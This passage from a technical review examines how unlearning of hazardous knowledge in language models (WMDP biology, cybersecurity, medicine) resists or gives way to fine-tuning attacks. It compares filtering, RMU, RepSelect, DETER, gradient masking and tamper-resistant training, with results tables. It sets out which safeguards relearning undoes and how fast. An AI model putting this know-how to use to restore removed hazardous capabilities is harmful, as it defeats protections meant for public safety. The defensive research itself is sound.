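$$\|\theta_f-\theta_0\|^2=\|\theta_f\|^2+\|\theta_0\|^2-2\,\theta_f^\top\theta_0\approx 2r^2$$

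and the distance is about $1.4r$. It measures the size of the weights and has nothing to do with what the models know. A second reference model, trained on all the data from new random weights, would be about as far from the first as the filtered model is.

Much of this distance arises because neurons are interchangeable, as in the three-weight example. A layer of 1,000 neurons has $1000!$ possible orders, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and nothing makes separately trained networks arrive at the same one. A fairer measurement would first reorder one model's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then compare the remaining distance with the distance between two reference models aligned in the same way.

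Reordering also shows that distance from the original weights can't be what slows relearning, even if more distant models tend to relearn more slowly. Suppose a developer reorders the neurons of an unlearned model before releasing it. Gradient descent and Adam apply the same rule to every neuron, so each step of full fine-tuning changes both versions in the same way, apart from the order of their neurons. Except for rounding errors, the two versions give the same outputs throughout and relearn at the same speed, although one may be far from $\theta_0$ and the other close.

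Siddiqui and colleagues' interventions are still the best evidence that pushing a model's weights away from their original values can help. Adding Weight Dist Reg after SCRUB or circuit breaking substantially improved resistance to relearning. But their methods create distance while training only on retained images, so nothing in the training preserves the network's knowledge of the forgotten ones. The farther the weights move, the more of that knowledge is likely to be overwritten. Distance would then be a sign of erasure rather than its cause, which would also explain why noise that erased little gave the Qwen model no real protection.

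The distance explanation remains plausible if distance is measured to the nearest weights that perform well on the forget domain. Reordering an unlearned model leaves that distance unchanged, because the competent models around it have reordered counterparts too. Searching all of weight space for the nearest competent model is infeasible, but an evaluator can fine-tune the unlearned model until it performs well on the forget domain and measure how far it has moved from $\theta_u$. This gives an upper bound on the distance and, unlike the distance from $\theta_0$, allows a fair comparison between unlearned and filtered models.

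## Checking whether a small change to the weights is enough for recovery

The size of a weight change can be measured by its rank as well as by distance. If unlearning only masks a subject, an update of very low rank should undo the masking, however many facts are masked. Teaching a filtered model many unrelated facts should take a higher rank, because each fact needs its own correction.

### One block over many facts

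The following toy example is illustrative and reduces a language model to a single matrix. $W_0$ stores $n$ facts as pairs of a key $k_i$, which stands for the question, and a value $v_i$, which stands for the answer. Every key contains the same topic direction $t$ and a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = t + u_i,\qquad W_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i^\top,\qquad W_0k_i=v_i$$

where $t$ and all the $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Unlearning adds one disruptive term, with $r$ a fixed vector and $c$ its strength:

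$$W_u = W_0 - c\,r\,t^\top,\qquad W_uk_i = v_i - c\,r$$

Every answer is now wrong by the same amount, and adding $c\,r\,t^\top$, a matrix of rank one, restores all $n$.

Fine-tuning can find most of this correction from a few facts. One gradient step on the squared error for $m$ of them, with step size $1/(m+1)$, changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\frac{c}{m+1}\;r\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}k_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

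This change also has rank one. It fully corrects the $m$ facts in the training data and removes $m/(m+1)$ of the error on every other fact, so training on nine facts removes 90% of the error on the others.

A filtered matrix that starts at zero has no such shortcut. If the $n$ values are linearly independent, it needs a rank-$n$ update, and the data must supply every value. After training on $m$ facts, it responds to an untaught key with $\frac{1}{m+1}\sum v_i$, which is close to the average of the learned values and contains no information about the missing one.

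Teaching doesn't always need a high rank, though. If 1,000 people were born in only four years, the values span four dimensions, and a rank-four update can store every birth year. Low-rank updates can also hold a lot of information. A rank-one correction to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the answers to all 785 questions in WMDP-Deduped amount to 1,570 bits. A filtered model might therefore learn a whole benchmark through a low-rank adapter if the data contained the answers. A firmer prediction is that a low-rank update should restore facts missing from the data in a masked model but can't teach them to a filtered one.

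Unlearning could also disrupt each fact differently, by subtracting $c\sum r_iu_i^\top$ with unrelated vectors $r_i$. Undoing that would take a rank-$n$ change to the weights, and retraining on some facts would not help with the others. Someone who knew the $r_i$ might still recover the values, so high-rank disruption isn't the same as erasure. Two methods from 2026 push unlearning toward this kind of disruption.

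### Why shared directions recover first

To look for shared directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Xiao and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the outputs of its feed-forward layers for forget-set text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along those components. Retraining on part of the forget set reversed the change along them, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along the minor components. NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which makes the feed-forward outputs orthogonal to their original values, produced the same pattern.

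Their explanation is a first-order account, which treats the activations as a linear function of small changes in the weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, the share of the unlearning change that $T_r$ steps of relearning reverse is roughly

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where $c$ is now a constant that depends on the training. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

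The derivation has a weak point. It assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same amount in all directions. If relearning simply pulled the activations back toward their original values, every component would then recover at the same rate. The dependence on variance has to come from the loss, and Xiao and colleagues don't work out that step in detail. Their appendix contains a more convincing version for a single linear layer. There, each step of relearning multiplies what remains of the unlearning by

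$$1-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the layer's inputs along direction $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the strength of the gradients at its output along direction $j$. Directions that many training texts activate shrink fastest. In the toy example, the shared direction is $n+1$ times as strong as any other, which is why a single step repairs it.

A separate argument concerns facts that the relearning data omit. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of the variation along component $k$ that texts on the same topic have in common. With $B$ texts in a batch, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about $\sqrt{B\rho_k/(1-\rho_k)}$. For a batch of 16, that is 12 when $\rho_k=0.9$ and 0.4 when $\rho_k=0.01$. When $\rho_k$ is low, the gradients from different texts mostly cancel, so further training on related text can't restore the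 parts of an omitted fact that depend on that component. This is the missing-information explanation applied to part of an unlearned model. But Xiao and colleagues assume that dominant components have a high $\rho_k$ and minor ones a low one, and don't report measuring it.

### How much resistance minor components add

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean activation and the largest principal components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mostly rewards changes along the minor components. They combined it with RMU and MLP Breaking, with and without CIR, an earlier method that filters common directions out of the gradients. The table gives the average probability (%) of the correct answer on held-out questions after retraining on the other questions.

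| Method | Cybersecurity | With MCU | Biology | With MCU | Years | With MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 26.4 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4%. MCU lowered recovery in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.4 points. CIR contributed more than MCU to the strongest combination. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered the cybersecurity score by 18.6 points, and then adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation in that combination gave a lower score on cybersecurity (28.5%) but higher scores on the other two sets. The held-out sets are small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences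 of a few points are uncertain.

The best evidence for the explanation is a control experiment. Xiao and colleagues started from MLP Breaking with CIR and removed 32 directions from the activations, chosen in three ways. After retraining, the cybersecurity score was 31.6% when they removed the top 32 components, 36.9% when they removed 32 middle components, and 37.6% when they removed 32 random directions. The last two scores are about the same as when they removed nothing, so the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant directions.

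Removing the mean activation also matters, as the toy example suggests. In that example, the mean of the keys is close to $t$, the direction that all the facts share. Ordinary principal component analysis would miss this direction because it subtracts the mean first. When Xiao and colleagues left the mean out of the directions they removed, the biology score after retraining rose from 26.4% to 35.4%, which is worse than without MCU. Omitting the mean made almost no difference on cybersecurity.

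Xiao and colleagues also repeated the component analysis with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. At every rank, the dominant components changed most and recovered most. This fits the low-rank prediction, but the results describe directions in the activations, not how many answers the model recovered at each rank.

### Keeping unlearning away from the directions that fine-tuning uses

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, computed the principal components of the forget-set activations and measured how much of each weight update fell along the top 50. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 34% for relearning (50 steps of fine-tuning on forget-set data), between 33% and 41% for four standard unlearning methods, and about 6% for their own method, RepSelect. Standard unlearning and relearning therefore change the weights along many of the same directions.

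These percentages don't show that relearning has a very low rank, because they cover only the part of the update that lies within the few hundred components that Sondej and colleagues analysed, and about two thirds of that part falls outside the top 50. In a smaller Llama model, where the researchers analysed 400 components, an evenly spread update would put 12.5% of that part in the top 50, while fine-tuning put 17% to 27% there, depending on the layer. Recovery favours the shared directions, but real updates are spread much more widely than the single correction in the toy example.

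Measurements by Sondej and colleagues suggest that the top components represent the forget set's topic, although their paper describes them as content shared with harmless text. The top ten components account for 19.3% of the variation on forget-set text and 4.5% on retain-set text, a ratio of 4.3, compared with 1.4 for components 300 to 400. The top components are therefore more specific to the forget set in relative terms, and the words most associated with them include "virus" and "infection". Avoiding them still makes sense, because each one accounts for far more of the variation on retain-set text than a low-ranked component does.

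RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out behaviour that the model might otherwise not show. It then sums the weight gradients over the set and splits the total into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. It shrinks the largest pieces, applies the result in a single update, and discards the adapter. If an edit maps the mean key to zero, the errors it causes average to zero over the facts, so no single shared correction can remove them. RepSelect only approximates such an edit, because it shrinks the largest pieces without eliminating them.

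A formal result puts a number on the overlap. If fine-tuning changes a matrix in proportion to the forget-set gradient, whose pieces have sizes $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the share of the change (in squared size) that falls outside the top $k$ directions is

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

With sizes of 10, 3, 1 and 1, for example, only 1.8% of the total squared size falls outside the top two directions. This limits how much fine-tuning can overwrite an edit confined to the remaining directions, but training could still restore an answer through other weights and leave the edit in place.

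### What RepSelect removed and what came back

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five common methods on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01. After relearning, RepSelect had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative. The table shows the probability per token, in per cent, of held-out biology answers for Llama 3.1 8B. NPO was the best of the other methods on this measure.

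| Change after unlearning | Never unlearned | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Much of the difference existed before relearning began. Under the tight limit on side effects, NPO had lowered the probability by only 2.3 points. Fine-tuning on related facts restored nearly half of that, compared with about 13% of the 14 points that RepSelect had removed. The limit alone can't explain the result, because when Sondej and colleagues relaxed it thirtyfold, the other methods still left the probability above 11% after relearning. At that setting RepSelect left it at 0.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%.

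They also restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally removed more knowledge, and relearning restored less of it. This tests the first-order account more directly than the comparison with other methods, because only the directions being updated differ between bands. The held-out biology questions weren't in the relearning data, so the small recovery on them means either that the facts are gone or that RepSelect suppressed each one separately.

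RepSelect worked less well on tendencies. For answers that encouraged cruelty to animals, the probability per token after relearning was only about 13% below that of a model that had not gone through unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds over tokens, so a particular 50-token answer would have about a thousandth of its original probability. But a model can express the same tendency in many other words, so a low probability for one wording is little evidence that the others are unlikely.

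### How repairing other text brings facts back

Relearning from unrelated text needs a further explanation, since that text doesn't train the model on the forgotten answers. *When Forgotten Facts Return* offers one for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each entity as a vector and score a fact using the vectors involved. Unlearning a fact moves the vectors of its entities, which also worsens the scores of true facts about the same entities. Later training on those true facts moves the vectors back, which restores the forgotten fact.

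The tangent kernel makes this precise. It measures, to first order, how much a training step on one example changes the model's score on another. Suppose an edit moves the weights in a direction that the scores of the new training data respond to with strength $\lambda$. In the linear approximation, the share of the edit that survives is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda+\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is smaller the longer the training lasts. If $\lambda$ is nine times $\sigma$, a tenth of the edit survives, and if the new data don't respond to the direction at all, the whole edit does. This is nearly the same rule as the exponential one of Xiao and colleagues. It differs in that the relevant directions come from whatever data the model trains on next, which need not resemble the forget set.

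The toy example can be extended to show what this could mean for a language model. Suppose the keys of retained texts contain the topic direction only weakly, with strength $s$, and otherwise share nothing with one another or with the forgotten facts. Unlearning then shifts their outputs by $-cs\,r$. Fine-tuning on $N$ such texts until their errors are gone also removes this share of the error on every forgotten fact:

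$$\frac{Ns^2}{1+Ns^2}$$

At $s=0.1$, fine-tuning on a hundred texts removes half of the block and fine-tuning on 10,000 removes 99%, though none of the texts concerns the subject. If unlearning had left no error on the retained texts, fine-tuning on them would have nothing to correct, and the block would stay.

Evidence from language models is consistent with this account but does not establish it. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken model recovered the suppressed knowledge after training on Wikipedia, while RepSelect, which had barely changed the model's predictions on such text, lost none of its effect. But the two experiments used different models and tests. A language model also has no separate vector for each entity, so the formula's separation between directions may not hold. In the knowledge graphs, a method designed to account for the repair reduced the excess recovery by 46% to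 82% compared with the strongest existing unlearning method.

### What low-rank updates can teach

The other half of the prediction is that it is hard to teach a model something it never learned using low-rank updates. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with procedures that customer-service agents follow, such as a travel booking with 14 steps and several decision points. The researchers generated 1,912 conversations that followed the procedure and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded 200 new conversations per model on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 regraded them as a check.

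| Training | Trainable weights | Task success, Claude | Task success, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 13 million | 2.50 | 3.69 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 26 million | 2.54 | 3.64 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 52 million | 2.44 | 3.48 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 104 million | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.1 billion | 4.11 | 4.32 |

The LoRA models finished at least 95% of their conversations, but often by skipping steps or ending too soon. They did worse than full fine-tuning throughout, though the size of the gap depended on the procedure and the judge. On a 55-step insurance procedure with an 8-billion-parameter model, Claude scored task success at 2.10 for LoRA at rank 128 and 4.47 for full fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 gave scores of 3.33 and 4.17. On a simpler technical support procedure, the gap in task success was small under both judges.

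Dennis and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to its limited rank. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that the best rank-128 approximation of the difference captured only 43% to 51% of its squared size. They conclude that no optimiser or learning rate could have made LoRA work. That doesn't follow, because full fine-tuning isn't designed to find the lowest-rank solution, and a quite different update of lower rank might produce the same behaviour. Some of the difference may also do nothing useful.

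The scores suggest a problem with training, because the larger adapter scored lower even though any update of rank 16 is also possible at rank 128. Dennis and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank and saw signs of overfitting. At rank 32, LoRA also reached a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning did (0.81 compared with 0.89) but followed the procedure less well, so measuring recovery by loss alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

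Procedures are also an imperfect proxy for a body of facts. To follow a procedure, a model has to keep track of a conversation and choose the next step, but to recall a birthday or a drug dose it only has to answer a particular question correctly. We therefore can't infer from the rank needed for a procedure how many unrelated facts a rank-16 adapter could hold.

By contrast, drawing out knowledge a model already has takes very little rank. Sondej and colleagues varied the rank of RepSelect's temporary adapter on a model that had not been unlearned. One pass over the biology statements lowered the loss on them by almost the same amount at each rank, from 3.42 to 2.63 at rank 2, 2.64 at rank 8 and 2.62 at rank 32. But the loss was measured on the training statements, so part of the drop could come from learning their style.

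### Varying rank on both kinds of model

The low-rank argument thus depends on two claims, one about recovery and one about new learning, which these studies test separately. Xiao and colleagues varied rank on unlearned models, and Dennis and colleagues varied it on models learning something new, but the two studies used different data, tasks and measures. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both kinds of model, but averaging their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs would have hidden any gap between the models that depended on rank.

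A direct test would fine-tune a filtered model and an unlearned one on the same data at a series of ranks, starting with rank one, and tune the learning rate separately for each model and rank. It would measure recall of three groups of facts: those in the fine-tuning data, forgotten facts that the data omit, and newly invented facts that the data teach to both models. If unlearning masked the forgotten facts, the omitted ones should return in the unlearned model even at the lowest ranks. Comparing the rank each model needs to learn the invented facts would again test for surviving machinery.

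## Testing whether stronger suppression closes the gap

Researchers made most of the unlearned models in these tests by briefly editing a fully trained model, so the models' fast recovery may only show that brief edits are weak. Several groups have tried stronger measures by suppressing a subject throughout pretraining, confining it to weights that a developer can delete, or training the model against simulated attacks.

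### Whether the gap is fundamental

One view is that the gap is fundamental. A filtered model never stored the facts, so the fine-tuning data must supply them, and by the bit-counting argument no training method can avoid this. The opposing view is that the gap exists only because current suppression methods change a finished model lightly and leave most of what it stored in place.

A simple formula shows where the two views conflict. Suppose that the supply of missing facts is all that limits relearning. The subject has $K$ facts, the fine-tuning data teach $r$ of them per token, and unlearning erased a share $e$ of them. Then

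$$N(\theta_f)=\frac{K}{r},\qquad N(\theta_u)=\frac{eK}{r},\qquad \frac{N(\theta_f)}{N(\theta_u)}=\frac{1}{e}$$

A tenfold gap would mean that unlearning erased a tenth of the facts. The formula allows $e$ to reach 1, so the need to supply missing facts can't by itself make the gap permanent. The fundamental view also depends on the claim that nobody can erase a subject from a trained model without ruining or rebuilding the rest of it.

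To refute that claim, a developer would have to produce a model that had learned the subject and kept its other abilities, but needed as many tokens as a filtered model to recover. The model would also have to regain none of the facts that the fine-tuning data omit. The view that the gap is an artifact is harder to refute, because someone could always find a better method. That view would lose support if stronger methods kept failing or worked only by damaging the model's other abilities.

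Since $e$ can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that no model should be harder to teach than a filtered model that knows nothing about the subject. If one is, something besides missing facts must be slowing its learning.

### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi added suppression to filtering. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as the unwanted subject. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens. On labelled test documents, this cutoff caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical.

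The DETER method uses the most medical of the removed documents (5% of the corpus) as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these documents at five times the current learning rate, or three times for the largest model. This adds about 2% to the compute.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until its loss on unseen PubMed text was as low as the unfiltered model's. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

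| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with each increase in model size, though the last comparison is less direct because the largest model was suppressed more gently. That model's loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. However, the fine-tuning needed to undo DETER fell from roughly 0.017% of pretraining tokens in the smallest model to 0.010% in the largest, because it increased about fivefold while pretraining increased about ninefold.

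The RMU column doesn't measure the gap between filtered and unlearned models, because the RMU models started from the filtered ones and had little medical knowledge to suppress.

The timing of suppression mattered in a comparison at 521 million parameters. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, the model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as the filtered model. The DETER model needed 13.5 times as many as the filtered model, and its general loss rose slightly less than with gradient ascent.

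This is more likely to come from alternating suppression with ordinary training than from early suppression keeping medical features from forming, since suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining was even more resistant, at 16.0 times. During the 50 steps between two suppression steps, training on retained text can undo a fragile block, much as fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking, so only suppression that withstands this training can build up. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this explanation.

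They also compared gradient ascent with six other suppression objectives at 113 million parameters. These included entropy maximisation, imitation of a smaller filtered model, and a version of gradient ascent that stops once a token's probability falls below that of a uniform guess. Plain gradient ascent gave the most resistance for a given increase in general loss. Most of the alternatives have a target and stop changing the model once it reaches that target. Gradient ascent never stops, which is a problem in a finished model but may be useful when ordinary pretraining keeps undoing the suppression.

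In one experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let a 113-million-parameter model learn medicine normally from the unfiltered corpus before they began suppression at 60% of pretraining. The ordinary training steps continued to teach medicine after that point. Suppression still increased the fine-tuning needed for recovery, but the trade-off between resistance to recovery and general loss was substantially worse than when they also filtered the documents. They suspect a larger model might have room to satisfy both objectives by keeping the knowledge while hiding it. This experiment comes closest to testing strong suppression of an ordinary model, but it covers only the smallest model size and one fine-tuning run.

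### High loss before an attack and resistance during it

A high loss on medical text doesn't mean that a model will be slow to relearn medicine. Optimisers such as AdamW and Muon keep running statistics of past gradients and use them to choose each step. In DETER, ordinary training and suppression update the same weights but keep separate statistics. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a version in which both use the same statistics. The table shows how much higher each loss was than the unfiltered model's, before fine-tuning.

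| Model | Statistics | Medical loss | Biology loss | Fine-tuning relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | Separate | +0.47 | +0.57 | 1.66 times |
| 113 million, Muon | Shared | +10.99 | +25.60 | 1.62 times |
| 224 million, AdamW | Separate | +8.11 | +2.02 | 3.35 times |
| 224 million, AdamW | Shared | +25.23 | +54.10 | 2.47 times |

In the smaller model, sharing raised the medical loss 23 times as much but gave no more resistance to fine-tuning, and in the larger model it gave less. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so an evaluator who looked only at the medical loss before fine-tuning would have wrongly judged sharing to be far more effective. Sharing also badly damaged the models' predictions on biology, although their loss on general text hardly changed.

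The main experiments show the same contrast. Before fine-tuning, both RMU and DETER left the largest filtered model making very poor predictions on PubMed. RMU raised its loss from 0.21 above the unfiltered model's to 4.05 above it, and fine-tuning removed all of this in about four steps. DETER raised the loss to 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, and recovery took about 51 steps.

Nobody knows yet why these models are slow to repair, because Glarou and Jaggi did not analyse the models' representations. DETER may have prevented or destroyed the features needed for medicine. It may also have left the weights in a state that responds weakly to fine-tuning.

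*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to produce that second state on purpose. In many language models, each feed-forward neuron has a gate with weights $w$ and input $h$. The gate's contribution to the gradient is

$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h,\qquad u=w^\top h$$

where $\phi$ is the SiLU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, and $c$ collects the rest of the gradient. The method picks out gates that matter for learning the forbidden capability and pushes their $u$ far below zero, where $\phi'$ is tiny. At $u=-10$ it is about $-0.0004$, compared with 0.5 at $u=0$, so the gradient through the gate is over a thousand times smaller. A model treated this way could be slow to learn a subject without having lost anything. The protection may also depend on the attacker's optimiser, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent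 size and can partly compensate for uniformly small gradients.

### What a model has regained when its loss recovers

Each fine-tuning step in Glarou and Jaggi's attack covers 40,960 tokens. The largest filtered model therefore reached the unfiltered model's loss in two or three steps, too few to learn medicine.

The models' performance on medical questions supports this. Glarou and Jaggi measured the models' loss on the correct answers to questions from four medical benchmarks, relative to the unfiltered model's loss. The table shows this relative loss for the 521-million-parameter models before fine-tuning and when their PubMed loss had recovered.

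| Model | Medical answers, before | Medical answers, at recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

By the time the filtered model counted as recovered, it answered medical questions slightly worse than it had before fine-tuning. It had probably learned what biomedical papers look like. The RMU and DETER models improved a lot but still did worse than the filtered model had before fine-tuning. Judged by their answers to medical questions, none of the four models had recovered.

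Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens for the largest. DETER's loss on medical answers stayed above the filtered model's to the end but converged with the token-filtered model's. One reading is that DETER and token filtering leave a model with about equally little medical knowledge, and DETER adds an obstacle that disappears after a few million tokens.

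The filtered models also knew some medicine from passages that the filter had missed, and suppression may have erased this knowledge. Under the formula above, DETER could then need more tokens than filtering, because the filtered model would have less of the subject left to learn. But token filtering removes many of those passages, and the largest DETER model still needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered one. Erasing leftover knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation, unless the token filter missed a great deal.

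The ratio of 20.4 is also imprecise, since it would be 17 if the filtered model had needed exactly three steps in every run and 26 if it had needed exactly two. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and all of them recovered their PubMed loss within the budget. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that suppression makes fine-tuning harder under the attacks they tried.

### Confining biology to weights that can be deleted

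Selective gradient masking, the method of *Beyond Data Filtering*, keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In every layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They then treated three kinds of article differently:

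- On articles labelled as biology, they computed the gradient as usual but set it to zero for all the unreserved weights, so only the reserved ones changed.
- On a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero while the model made its predictions, so it learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, they trained the whole model normally.

After pretraining, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (the strict filter). They then fine-tuned all the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each model's loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

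| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU started from a model that had learned biology, so this table does measure the gap, which is 6.5 to 7 times. Selective gradient masking closes the gap completely. The whole model had trained on every biology article, but after the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the remaining model relearned biology as slowly as a strictly filtered model learned it.

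Some of this resistance might come from general weakness, since the method left the model with a higher loss on general text than either filter did. To check, the researchers fine-tuned filtered models that they had stopped early in pretraining, when their general loss was equally high. Late in fine-tuning, the masked model's loss converged with that of the matched weakly filtered model. General weakness may therefore account for a small lead over filtering, but not for the large lead over RMU. The method slows learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

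The method also tolerates labelling errors that would weaken a filter. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled Spanish text had mostly updated the reserved weights, which were already better at Spanish. Leakage into the remaining weights shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

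The same rule is much less effective on a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. The aim is to move hazardous knowledge into new experts and then delete those experts. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion. Masking keeps new text about the hazardous subject from changing the original experts, but it doesn't remove what they already store. Combining two further mechanisms that push the knowledge out of the original experts and route text about the subject to the new ones left less hazardous knowledge behind.

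### Why filtering looks so weak next to DETER

The weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million tokens to recover, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model of similar size, with 224 million parameters, needed 0.12 million. The choice of text probably explains much of this 700-fold difference, which is too large for model size to explain.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the pretraining data, fine-tuning data and test articles all came from Wikipedia. The filtered model had already learned how Wikipedia articles are written, so it could only lower its loss by learning about biology. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion pretraining tokens, or about 137 million. The filtered model therefore needed about 60% as much biology text as the unfiltered model had trained on, while the RMU model needed less than 10%. These results are close to what the missing-information explanation predicts.

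Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages and tested on scientific papers. Even the unfiltered model had little exposure to the style of such papers, and the largest filtered model's loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. A model could make up that difference by learning the style alone.

O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens, but they also had a harder target. The evaluation used questions about specific facts, and the baseline had trained on 550 billion tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models trained on about 20 billion, so their unfiltered model had learned much less medicine. O'Brien and colleagues also used a single learning rate, which may have slowed recovery.

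The low token counts for filtering in the DETER experiments therefore reflect an easy threshold more than a weakness of filtering. The ranking of the methods could still hold under a harder threshold, since the experiments applied the same test to all of them, but the ratio of 20 may not.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and prepares it for fine-tuning directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first suppressed hazardous knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They then ran 750 rounds of a procedure they call TAR. In each round they simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps, measured how well the suppression had survived, and adjusted the original weights to make it survive better. The objective is

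$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still performs badly on the subject. Tracing the gradient back through all 64 steps would take too much compute. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applied the gradient at the attacked model directly to the original.

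Whether suppression lasts again depends on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When training rewarded a high next-token loss after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell quickly. When training rewarded high entropy instead, the model eventually learned to keep the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

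The table gives WMDP accuracy before the attacks and averaged over up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column shows the change in accuracy on retained exam subjects.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before and after | TAR, before and after | Retained subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3% to 54.7% |
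| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2% to 56.5% |
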